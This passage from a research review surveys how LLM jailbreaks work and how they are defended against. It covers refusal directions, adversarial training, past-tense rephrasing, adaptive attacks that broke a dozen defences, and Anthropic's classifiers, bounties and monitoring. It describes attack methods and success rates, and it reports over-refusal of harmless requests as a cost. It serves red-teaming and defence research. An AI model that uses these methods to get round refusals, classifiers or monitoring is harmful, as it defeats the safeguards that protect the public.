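A vector taken from GCG stopped every hand-written attack in the test, and vectors from hand-written attacks stopped nearly all the other attacks. The random vector stopped far fewer, often by garbling the answer. Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. With the GCG vector added, Qwen1.5 14B answered 92.9% of harmful requests that had no jailbreak, compared with none with a random vector.

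This is the best evidence that simple and optimised attacks have something in common, and it comes from changing the model rather than just observing it. But subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply strengthen the refusal signal. In that case, subtracting one vector could stop two attacks that prevent refusal by different means.

The choice of attacks also made a common result more likely. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and another cipher, as well as attacks that take several messages. Ciphers are the clearest examples of mismatched generalisation, so they are among the attacks most likely to work differently from refusal suppression. They did include an attack that splits a request into pieces and asks the model to join them, and vectors from other attacks stopped it too.

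### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested a larger set of attacks in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* and reached a different conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether each prompt would succeed. On attack types seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% of the time for the other two.

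The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues say had no safety training, did consistently better on unseen attacks. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks depend on different features of the prompt.

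However, a probe can also fail on a new attack because it only detects the format of the prompt, even if all the attacks weaken the same refusal signal. Suppose that nearly all the training prompts in an unusual format succeed and nearly all those asking for poems fail. A probe could score well on these prompts just by detecting the format, but it would be useless for predicting which role-play prompts succeed.

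Kirch and colleagues showed that the patterns their probes found affect whether jailbreaks succeed. Shifting a model's activations toward patterns that predicted success nearly doubled the success rate. Non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones, which is a problem for the idea that a single direction explains all jailbreaks. But these probes were trained on many attacks at once, so the experiment doesn't show that each type of attack has its own mechanism.

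#### More than one direction

Later work has also complicated the picture of refusal itself. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for whole sets of directions that control refusal. It starts from several directions at right angles to each other, b₁ to bₖ, and combines them as

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least zero.

The possible combinations form a cone. In all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models it tested, the study found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. Two attacks could therefore both suppress refusal while acting on different parts of the cone.

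*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but adding any of these directions had much the same effect: the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The paper's explanation is that the categories share a core of features that produce refusal, while other features specific to each category affect the style of the refusal. When the researchers removed directions instead of adding them, several components of refusal remained, so disabling one direction may not disable refusal completely.

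#### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could comply with a harmful request because it fails to notice the harm, or because it notices and doesn't refuse. Ball and colleagues found signs that models fail to notice, since most successful jailbreaks weakened a signal for harmfulness at the end of the user's request. But attacks that weakened the signal more didn't consistently succeed more often. On Qwen1.5 14B, one role-play attack worked on 96.9% of requests even though it reduced the signal less than other attacks did. They cautioned that this evidence was only correlational.

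They may have measured refusal as well as harmfulness. They took their signal from the end of the request, where a model's activations are tied to its decision to refuse, according to Arditi and colleagues. When they averaged over the whole request instead, the drop was smaller on three of the four models. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues later separated the two signals by measuring harmfulness at the request and refusal just after it. Their interventions showed that a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing even when the model still registers the request as harmful.

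*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar signal during harmful answers. The researchers interrupted an answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then read the model's activations at that marker. Those activations made harmful and harmless answers easy to tell apart, increasingly so as the answers grew longer. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. At least in these models, the model can still recognise harm well after it should have refused.

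Attacks based on lies may exploit a different weakness from GCG or a prefilled opening. With GCG or prefilling, a model may detect that a request is harmful and answer anyway. If a user convincingly claims to be testing their own server, there may be no apparent harm for the model to detect. Making the model refuse whenever it detects harm could therefore stop GCG and prefilling but leave the lie as effective as before.

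### What remains to be tested

Researchers have shown that many attacks on open models share a last step, the loss of a refusal signal that can be restored from outside, but not that the attacks cause this loss in the same way. A direct test would use GCG, role play, false claims and ciphers on one model, then restore only the refusal signal to the level it has when the same request is made plainly. If ciphers still worked, they would have to depend on something else. The test would also include harmless requests in the same formats as a control. If the model began refusing those too, restoring the signal would only have made it more cautious.

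An attack on a reasoning model could also work without changing the refusal signal at first, by leading the model to reason its way to a harmful answer. The experiments by Arditi, Ball and Kirch and their colleagues couldn't detect this because they used models that answer straight away. Conley and Chang found that switching on reasoning halved the success of single-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, but Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion still worked on three models with reasoning switched on. Both studies looked only at the models' answers, so they don't show whether reasoning strengthens the same refusal signal or gives the model a separate chance to detect the harm.

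## Does training against known patterns protect a model against new ones?

If most jailbreaks combine a few familiar patterns, a developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests in each pattern and hope that it also refuses them in new combinations. This works only if the model learns to recognise a harmful request in any framing. If it learns to recognise only the framings, it will refuse the attacks it has seen and many harmless prompts that resemble them, but it will still comply with harmful requests in framings it hasn't seen.

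### Training on a broad set of tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* built a training set from the tactics it had found in chat logs. Language models disguised plain harmful requests by combining two to seven tactics chosen at random. The full set has 262,000 prompts with answers, and about half of the prompts are harmless. Some harmless prompts are plain requests that contain alarming words, and others look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous.

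The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of the new set. The table's first three columns of figures show how often attacks or harmful requests succeeded. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

| Safety examples added | New disguised requests | DAN templates | Plain requests | Harmless prompts refused |
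|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Training the model to refuse plain harmful requests did little to help it refuse the same kinds of request in disguise. Training on disguised requests helped a great deal, and when the training included all four kinds of example, wrong refusals barely increased. The model wrongly refused 8.8% of harmless plain requests that contained alarming words, about the same as before.

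The 1.7% success rate makes the method look better than it is, because the test attacks came from the same process and used the same tactics as the training attacks. The DAN templates are a better test because people wrote them separately. Their success rate was 49.7% after training on an older mix with ordinary refusals, so the fall to 14.0% is real progress. But giving the model a role with no rules is among the most familiar tactics, and templates that used it still succeeded eight times as often as the test attacks.

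Without the harmless examples in its training, the model refused over half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, yet the DAN jailbreak worked more than twice as often. A likely explanation is that a model trained only on harmful examples learns to refuse anything written in the style of the training attacks, which doesn't help against attacks in another style. When harmless prompts share that style, the model has to base its refusals on the request itself.

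The amount of safety data mattered too. As few as 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, for the model to respond properly more than 95% of the time.

### Questions about the past

A much simpler attack got past models with far more safety training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned 100 harmful requests into questions about how people had done such things in the past, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 20 versions of each question. The success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

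Repetition explains only part of this, because a single version of each question succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. A second judge gave lower rates, 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude, perhaps because some answers read more like history than instructions.

Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat history as harmless.

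Two comparisons in the study suggest that the models had learned to resist particular attacks. GCG suffixes found on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o, by the second judge's count. But questions about the past worked at least as well on GPT-4o as on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mazeika and colleagues had trained another model, R2D2, to resist GCG, but questions about the past raised the success rate on it from 23% to 98%.

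#### Repairing the gap

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse such questions. They used 394 questions about the past, based on 50 of the harmful requests, and mixed them with different amounts of ordinary conversation. The table shows results on the other 50 requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
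|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples of one pattern were enough for the model to refuse harmful requests it had never seen in that pattern. This supports training on patterns the developer already knows. But a developer working from the seven common families would have had little reason to include past-tense requests, although someone could argue afterwards that they belong with other ways of making a request look respectable.

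The retrained model stopped the attack completely only when it also refused at least 22% of the harmless requests, up from 3% before retraining. The harmless requests weren't questions about the past, so the table doesn't show how often the retrained model would refuse to discuss history.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the results of attacks that, unlike those above, were designed to beat particular defences. They tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

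The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first was a gradient search based on GCG. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model so that successful prompts became more likely. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

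| Defence | Method | Threat | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO | Protective text in the prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marking trusted text | Prompt injection | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request | Prompt injection | 95% or more |
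| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters | Prompt injection | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Comparing two runs of the model | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Prompt injection | Every case tested |

Only Circuit Breakers and RPO are defences against jailbreaks, and only Circuit Breakers trains the model, so the direct evidence about training against known jailbreaks comes from a single defence. StruQ and MetaSecAlign also train on attacks prepared in advance, and they failed in the same way, which makes the result more convincing.

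To break Circuit Breakers, the researchers used an attacker model with no safety training and gave it a description of the defence. In each session, the attacker made five attempts in a row at one request and received the target's answer and a score after each attempt. The researchers ran 32 sessions per request and used the results to update the attacker's weights. They allowed a lot of computation because they wanted to know whether the defence could be broken at all.

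A defence may therefore make attacks harder even if they still succeed 100% of the time. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. The evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 100% of the time against the ordinary Llama model, but it typically needed 37 queries to break MetaSecAlign and 14 to break the ordinary model. The training more than doubled the number of queries needed, though 37 is still very few.

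#### Familiar framings in new words

The successful attacks were often readable and used well-known framings. One that beat RPO presented the request as research for a spy thriller. Many that beat the trained models imitated messages from the system, and several prompt injections described the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the results of the evolutionary search.

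So the defences failed even though the attacks used old patterns. An attacker who can keep rewording a familiar framing doesn't need to invent a new one. However, a language model wrote the prompts used in the search, and its training data probably described many published attacks, so it may have been unlikely to produce anything new.

#### People against automated search

The human contest covered only prompt injection. People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 combinations of model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each.

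Much of that gap comes from comparing hundreds of people with one run of the search. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Several runs of the search would probably also have done better than one.

The choice of model could matter more than the added defence. The search succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, which was less often than on Gemini 2.5 Pro with most of the defences. A fixed set of attacks had failed every time on GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who used only that test would have missed this weakness.

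Fixed tests can be just as misleading for jailbreaks. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) refined standard harmful prompts with software that normally improves prompts for ordinary tasks. The average danger score of Qwen 3 8B's answers rose from 0.09 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that rise may come from answers that the evaluator scored too highly, because the software was optimising for the evaluator's score.

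### Generating attacks during training

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all learned from attacks that their developers had prepared. With a fixed set D of attacks, training looks for model weights θ that make

average over x in D of harm(θ, x)

as small as possible, where harm(θ, x) measures how harmful the model's answer to x is. Once the model refuses everything in D, it has nothing more to learn from the set, even if a slightly different prompt would still work.

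The alternative is to search for new attacks on the current version of the model throughout training. The quantity to reduce is then

average over requests s of [the largest harm(θ, a(s)) for any attack a in A],

where A contains all the attacks that the search can produce. When the model learns to resist one attack, the search moves on to another. In practice it finds strong attacks rather than the strongest, so the model trains on an approximation.

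According to Nasr and colleagues, research on image classifiers showed that only this second kind of training gives meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack in A. R2D2, for example, was trained against new GCG suffixes found during training, which made it resistant to GCG but not to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past.

#### Training an attacker and a defender together

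A language model can produce a much wider range of attacks than GCG. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, an attacker and a defender, against each other in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. It earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, and the defender earns a reward for doing the opposite. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training, with refusals of harmless requests in the last row.

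| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| DAN templates | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused | 0.0% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 30.1% |

The attacker used in training wrote only readable text, but the models also became more resistant to GCG, so the protection extended somewhat beyond the training attacks. It was incomplete even against readable attacks. DAN still worked on Llama almost as often as before, even though Llama had begun refusing nearly a third of the harmless prompts.

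Paulus and colleagues ran the PAIR and TAP attacks with default settings. An attacker who tuned them against this defence, as Nasr and colleagues tuned their own attacks, would probably succeed more often.

Most of the benefit remained even when the attacker didn't improve. Disguised requests from the *WildTeaming at Scale* data succeeded against Qwen 69.6% of the time before training. That rate fell to 16.6% after training against an attacker that kept producing new rewrites but never learned to improve them, and to 8.5% when the attacker did learn. A developer might therefore get much of the protection from a steady supply of varied rewrites.

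#### When the attacker repeats itself

Once a learning attacker finds a framing that works, it gets more reward by repeating it than by exploring. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacker and a defender with a different algorithm and saw the attacker settle on a few framings. Two published methods for keeping its wording varied didn't make it change its strategy. The attack success rate against the defender fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN templates. The researchers suspect that the smaller drop was due to the narrow range of training attacks.

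An attacker can settle on a few patterns during training, and the defender then learns to resist only those. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) discouraged this repetition by periodically training the target to refuse every successful prompt found so far, then restarting the attacker from scratch. Models trained on the resulting prompts resisted an average of 99.71% of test attacks, compared with 91.00% for the best earlier method. However, the prompts were mostly plain harmful requests to small models, so the result shows that the method finds a wider range of harmful topics but provides little evidence about disguised requests.

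More recent work applies the idea to requests spread over several messages. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that defenders trained this way were harder to jailbreak on nearly every harmful topic in two benchmarks. It also cautions that a lower jailbreak success rate doesn't prove better judgement, because a model can lower the rate by refusing more requests of every kind.

#### GPT-Red

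OpenAI has tried this kind of training on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Early versions trained against only one defender and settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. When the attacker trained against many defenders at once, it learned to look for the particular weaknesses of each.

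The company used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, mainly against prompt injection. The attacks became more elaborate as the defenders improved. Early ones told the model to ignore its instructions, while later ones imitated the model's reasoning so that it would mistake the attacker's plan for its own. On a test made up of these imitations, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

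Wallace and colleagues checked whether the protection carried over by training GPT-5.6 only on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also kept some types of task out of training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In another exercise with unfamiliar tasks, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded.

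These are the best published results for this approach, but most of the tests used the same attacker that had supplied the training data. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack from a 2025 contest between human attackers, but those attacks were a fixed set written for older models. A stronger test would let people, or an attacker with a different training history, develop attacks against GPT-5.6 itself.

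There is also little sign that the gains extend to jailbreaks, which made up a smaller part of GPT-Red's training. Ma and colleagues' coding agents still jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the same generation, on every request.

### Teaching models to reason about safety rules

Another approach is to train the model to work out whether a request is harmful before it answers. OpenAI introduced a version called deliberative alignment in 2024. A reasoning model is given a request and written safety rules, reasons about which rules apply, and then answers. The developer keeps the best examples, removes the rules from their prompts, and trains a model on them so that it learns to recall and apply the rules. The trained model can be the one that wrote the examples or a weaker one, as in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

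If this works, the model could apply a rule to a framing it had never seen. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested this on two small models with 500 training examples. They compared reasoning about detailed rules with reasoning about a few simple rules and sample cases, and with a stock refusal without reasoning. The table shows how often two attacks, PAIR and the persuasion-based PAP, succeeded.

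| Training | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Stock refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Simple rules and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Cases worked better than detailed rules in all four comparisons. But stock refusals worked better than both in three of the four, and the difference was largest on Deepthought-8B, the one model built to reason. Stock refusals also made the models turn down many more harmless requests, so part of their advantage comes from refusing more often in general. The experiment used 500 examples and models with eight billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve with the same method.

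Andriushchenko and Flammarion's questions about the past succeeded on 78% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason about the company's policies. The summaries of its reasoning often mentioned that a question might be harmful, but the model still answered because the question was about history. However, its answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models.

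A model can recognize during its reasoning that a request is harmful and still comply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identify harmful prompts. Their internal refusal signal stays strong through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply just before the answer begins.

Reasoning should be most useful when a harmful request is split into parts that each look harmless. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this by scattering the pieces of a harmful aim through a long text. After safety training designed for reasoning models, with either SafePATH or STAR-1, a seven-billion-parameter model refused every time the text stated the aim outright, but it refused less reliably when it had to put the pieces together. The training also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1.6%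 to 41.2% with SafePATH and 36.4% with STAR-1.

Some of these refusals seem to be reactions to single words. In an example from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained with STAR-1 refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". A model trained to assess the user's intent, without a list of policies, answered the same request.

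## What changes when separate classifiers guard the model?

None of these training methods stopped every kind of attack. Some companies therefore no longer rely on the model alone to refuse requests about the subjects that worry them most, such as biological weapons. They also use safeguard classifiers to check prompts and answers.

### Two or three checks at once

A refusal comes from the same model that would write the harmful answer. That model also has to follow instructions and be helpful, so a user can give it reasons to comply. A classifier only reads a text and scores how likely it is to be harmful, and the surrounding software blocks the exchange if the score is too high. Telling the classifier not to apologise, or how to begin its answer, therefore achieves little.

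An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. The attacker now needs a prompt that looks harmless to the input classifier, gets the model to answer, and leads to an answer that looks harmless to the output classifier. The chance of success is

p(success) = p(prompt passes) × p(model answers, given that) × p(answer passes, given both).

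If the three chances are 20%, 50% and 10%, the attack works 1% of the time.

It is hard to satisfy all three conditions with one simple pattern. A role or a false claim may get the model to answer, but instructions for making a nerve agent look the same whoever asked for them, so the output classifier can still block the answer. A cipher can hide both the request and the answer, but then the model has to read and write in cipher, which makes weaker models much less accurate.

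Extra checks help less if they all fail on the same prompts. If every prompt that gets past the input classifier also gets past the model and the output classifier, the last two probabilities are close to one and the input classifier provides almost all the protection.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's version is the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model with no safety training wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers then created more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them as known jailbreaks, alone and in combination. Another model wrote new attacks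 from descriptions of old ones.

The output classifier estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. It can therefore stop an answer partway, and users don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked before they start reading.

This approach also trains against known patterns, but it trains a classifier instead of the model. The training carried over fairly well to new patterns. The 5,681 test jailbreaks used techniques left out of the training data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. Adding more kinds of transformation to the training data generally improved the classifiers. However, the test jailbreaks were a fixed set, and the academic filters that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also looked strong against fixed sets.

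### A private exercise and a public one

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bug bounty. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

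The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions, but none answered more than five when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave.

This result is little evidence about a product that people could use, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a classifier that refuses that much will also block many attacks. But the result may overstate what the attackers achieved. In the most successful reports, they mainly reworded the question until it was nearly harmless or got the model to produce very long answers that happened to match the grader's list of details. None of the successful reports used an established universal jailbreak that keeps the request openly harmful.

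The researchers also took a random tenth of the prompts from the exercise and tried them with different layers of protection.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that worked on an unprotected model, while the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to safety training, because the participants wrote their prompts to overcome the model's refusals. But they also had to get past the classifiers, and they mostly failed.

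Anthropic then ran a different test from 3 to 10 February 2025, inviting the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's 2025 post on the demo, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline one, whose prompt had to include parts of the answer to the last question. The other two did not use a single method that met the contest's definition of universal.

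The best strategies in the public test were already familiar from the forums of 2023, including ciphers, role play, harmless words substituted for chemical names, and text that imitated system instructions. So with the classifiers in place, people had to spend days finding a version of an old attack that passed every check, but they didn't have to invent a new kind of attack.

Participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon could only learn this by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, whereas a company could normally fix a weakness as soon as it noticed one.

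#### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Both exercises rewarded universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting the necessary detail at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting it for all of ten steps is

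0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

A universal jailbreak that works 99% of the time raises this to about 90%. This calculation is crude, since a real attacker could retry the failed steps or look them up elsewhere. But it shows why a classifier can be useful even if it lets some harmful answers through.

### The cost in false refusals

After the private exercise, the researchers retrained the classifiers with a longer list of harmless content. On 5,000 real conversations, Claude refused about 19 more with the new classifiers than with none, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that could be due to chance. The new classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

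The 0.38-point figure is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With the broader rules from the private exercise, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. People who ask about chemistry see more false refusals than everyone else, so even a low average can mean a serious nuisance for a small group of scientists.

### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers could miss attacks because one checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the prompt. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks each answer together with its prompt.

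This classifier took more compute to run, so they added a first stage that takes little. In the final version, that stage is a probe that reads the activations Claude already produces as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's errors. However, the probe is not a fully separate check, since it relies on the guarded model's own activations.

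Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid red-teamers. In the table, a jailbreak is "serious" if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Harmless traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
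| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Compute use clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the final system faced far fewer attempts than the first. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks and 1.1 universal ones. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the first would have a 12% chance of showing at most one serious jailbreak and a 32% chance of showing no universal one. The systems also guarded different models, and the company changed the questions and payments over the course of testing.

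A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. The bounty for the third system in the table found none, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme later found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final system had 1,736 hours of testing, less than half as much as the public demo. The demo's only universal jailbreak came in its last two days.

Bounties measure a defence, and each report also gives the developer something to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's cyber security and AI security agencies broadly welcomed programmes that pay the public to find ways past AI safeguards.

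### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has specialists who attack the safeguards of leading companies and measure each defence by how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For questions about biological misuse, the specialists needed ten minutes and a publicly known attack to find one in the first model, and more than seven hours and a new attack in the second. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

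The attackers who took a few hours do this for a living, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. This measure is rough because it depends on who is attacking and what they have already tried. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

The protection also covers only some subjects. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at the institute needed about five hours to break one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Safety training covered both, so the difference probably comes mostly from the extra protection that companies give to biology. Davies credits progress in resisting jailbreaks to that kind of investment, including separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public contest on attacking AI agents, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the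 variation in how well they resisted attacks.

Some subjects are also easier to guard. Few people have a harmless reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a classifier can block such requests without turning away many legitimate users. Hacking requests are harder to block, because a classifier can't check a claim of ownership any better than the model can. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

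### Different attacks for different checks

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search got past the deployed classifiers of both Anthropic and OpenAI, while a simple human-written jailbreak was enough to overcome the models' own refusals.

Most experiments compare simple and optimised attacks by how well they overcome one model's refusals, but an attacker facing a model guarded by classifiers can use both, each against the check it suits. A simple attack that beats a more elaborate one on an unguarded model may therefore be useless on its own against a product with classifiers. Text that gets past a classifier, meanwhile, may not get the model to answer.

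UK AISI describes jailbreaks of the main model as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, which suggests that the model's refusals are now the easier safeguard to overcome. On subjects without a classifier, an attacker only has to overcome those refusals.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar division when they tried their 28 jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests, with Anthropic's latest classifier guarding three Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier. Only the optimised attack evaded it at a high rate and reduced accuracy only slightly on all three models. A few complicated ciphers also got through often, but they reduced the models' ability by about a third.

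But simple attacks sometimes get past classifiers too. One template in the same test, a form of prompt injection, got past the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models. People had also beaten earlier classifiers without an optimised attack, for example in the public demo. Many of the 28 attacks came from Anthropic's own bounty, so the company had probably trained the classifier on some of them or on similar ones. Their failure may show more about how well the classifier blocks reported attacks than about how well it resists simple attacks in general. Search has been the more dependable way past the best classifiers so far, but no published test has compared people and search against the same classifier with equal budgets.

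### Monitoring across many queries

People and algorithms both fail many times before they get past a good classifier. A classifier that judges each exchange alone doesn't use those failures as evidence, so it would assess an account's next prompt the same way even if that account had already triggered it 10,000 times.

Suppose a classifier misses one in 1,000 harmful attempts. An attacker who can try 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance is

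1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%.

Such a rule doesn't make the classifier more accurate, but it forces the attacker to use dozens of accounts. It would have little effect on ordinary users, because at the successor's refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries would rarely have more than two blocked. A biologist who works on dangerous pathogens could have far more blocked, so a company would need a person to review such accounts before closing them.

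UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring because a better classifier may not stop a search that can keep producing new texts. The institute ran its attack on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned. The attack was therefore a fair test of the classifier, but a harsher test of the whole service than most attackers could carry out.

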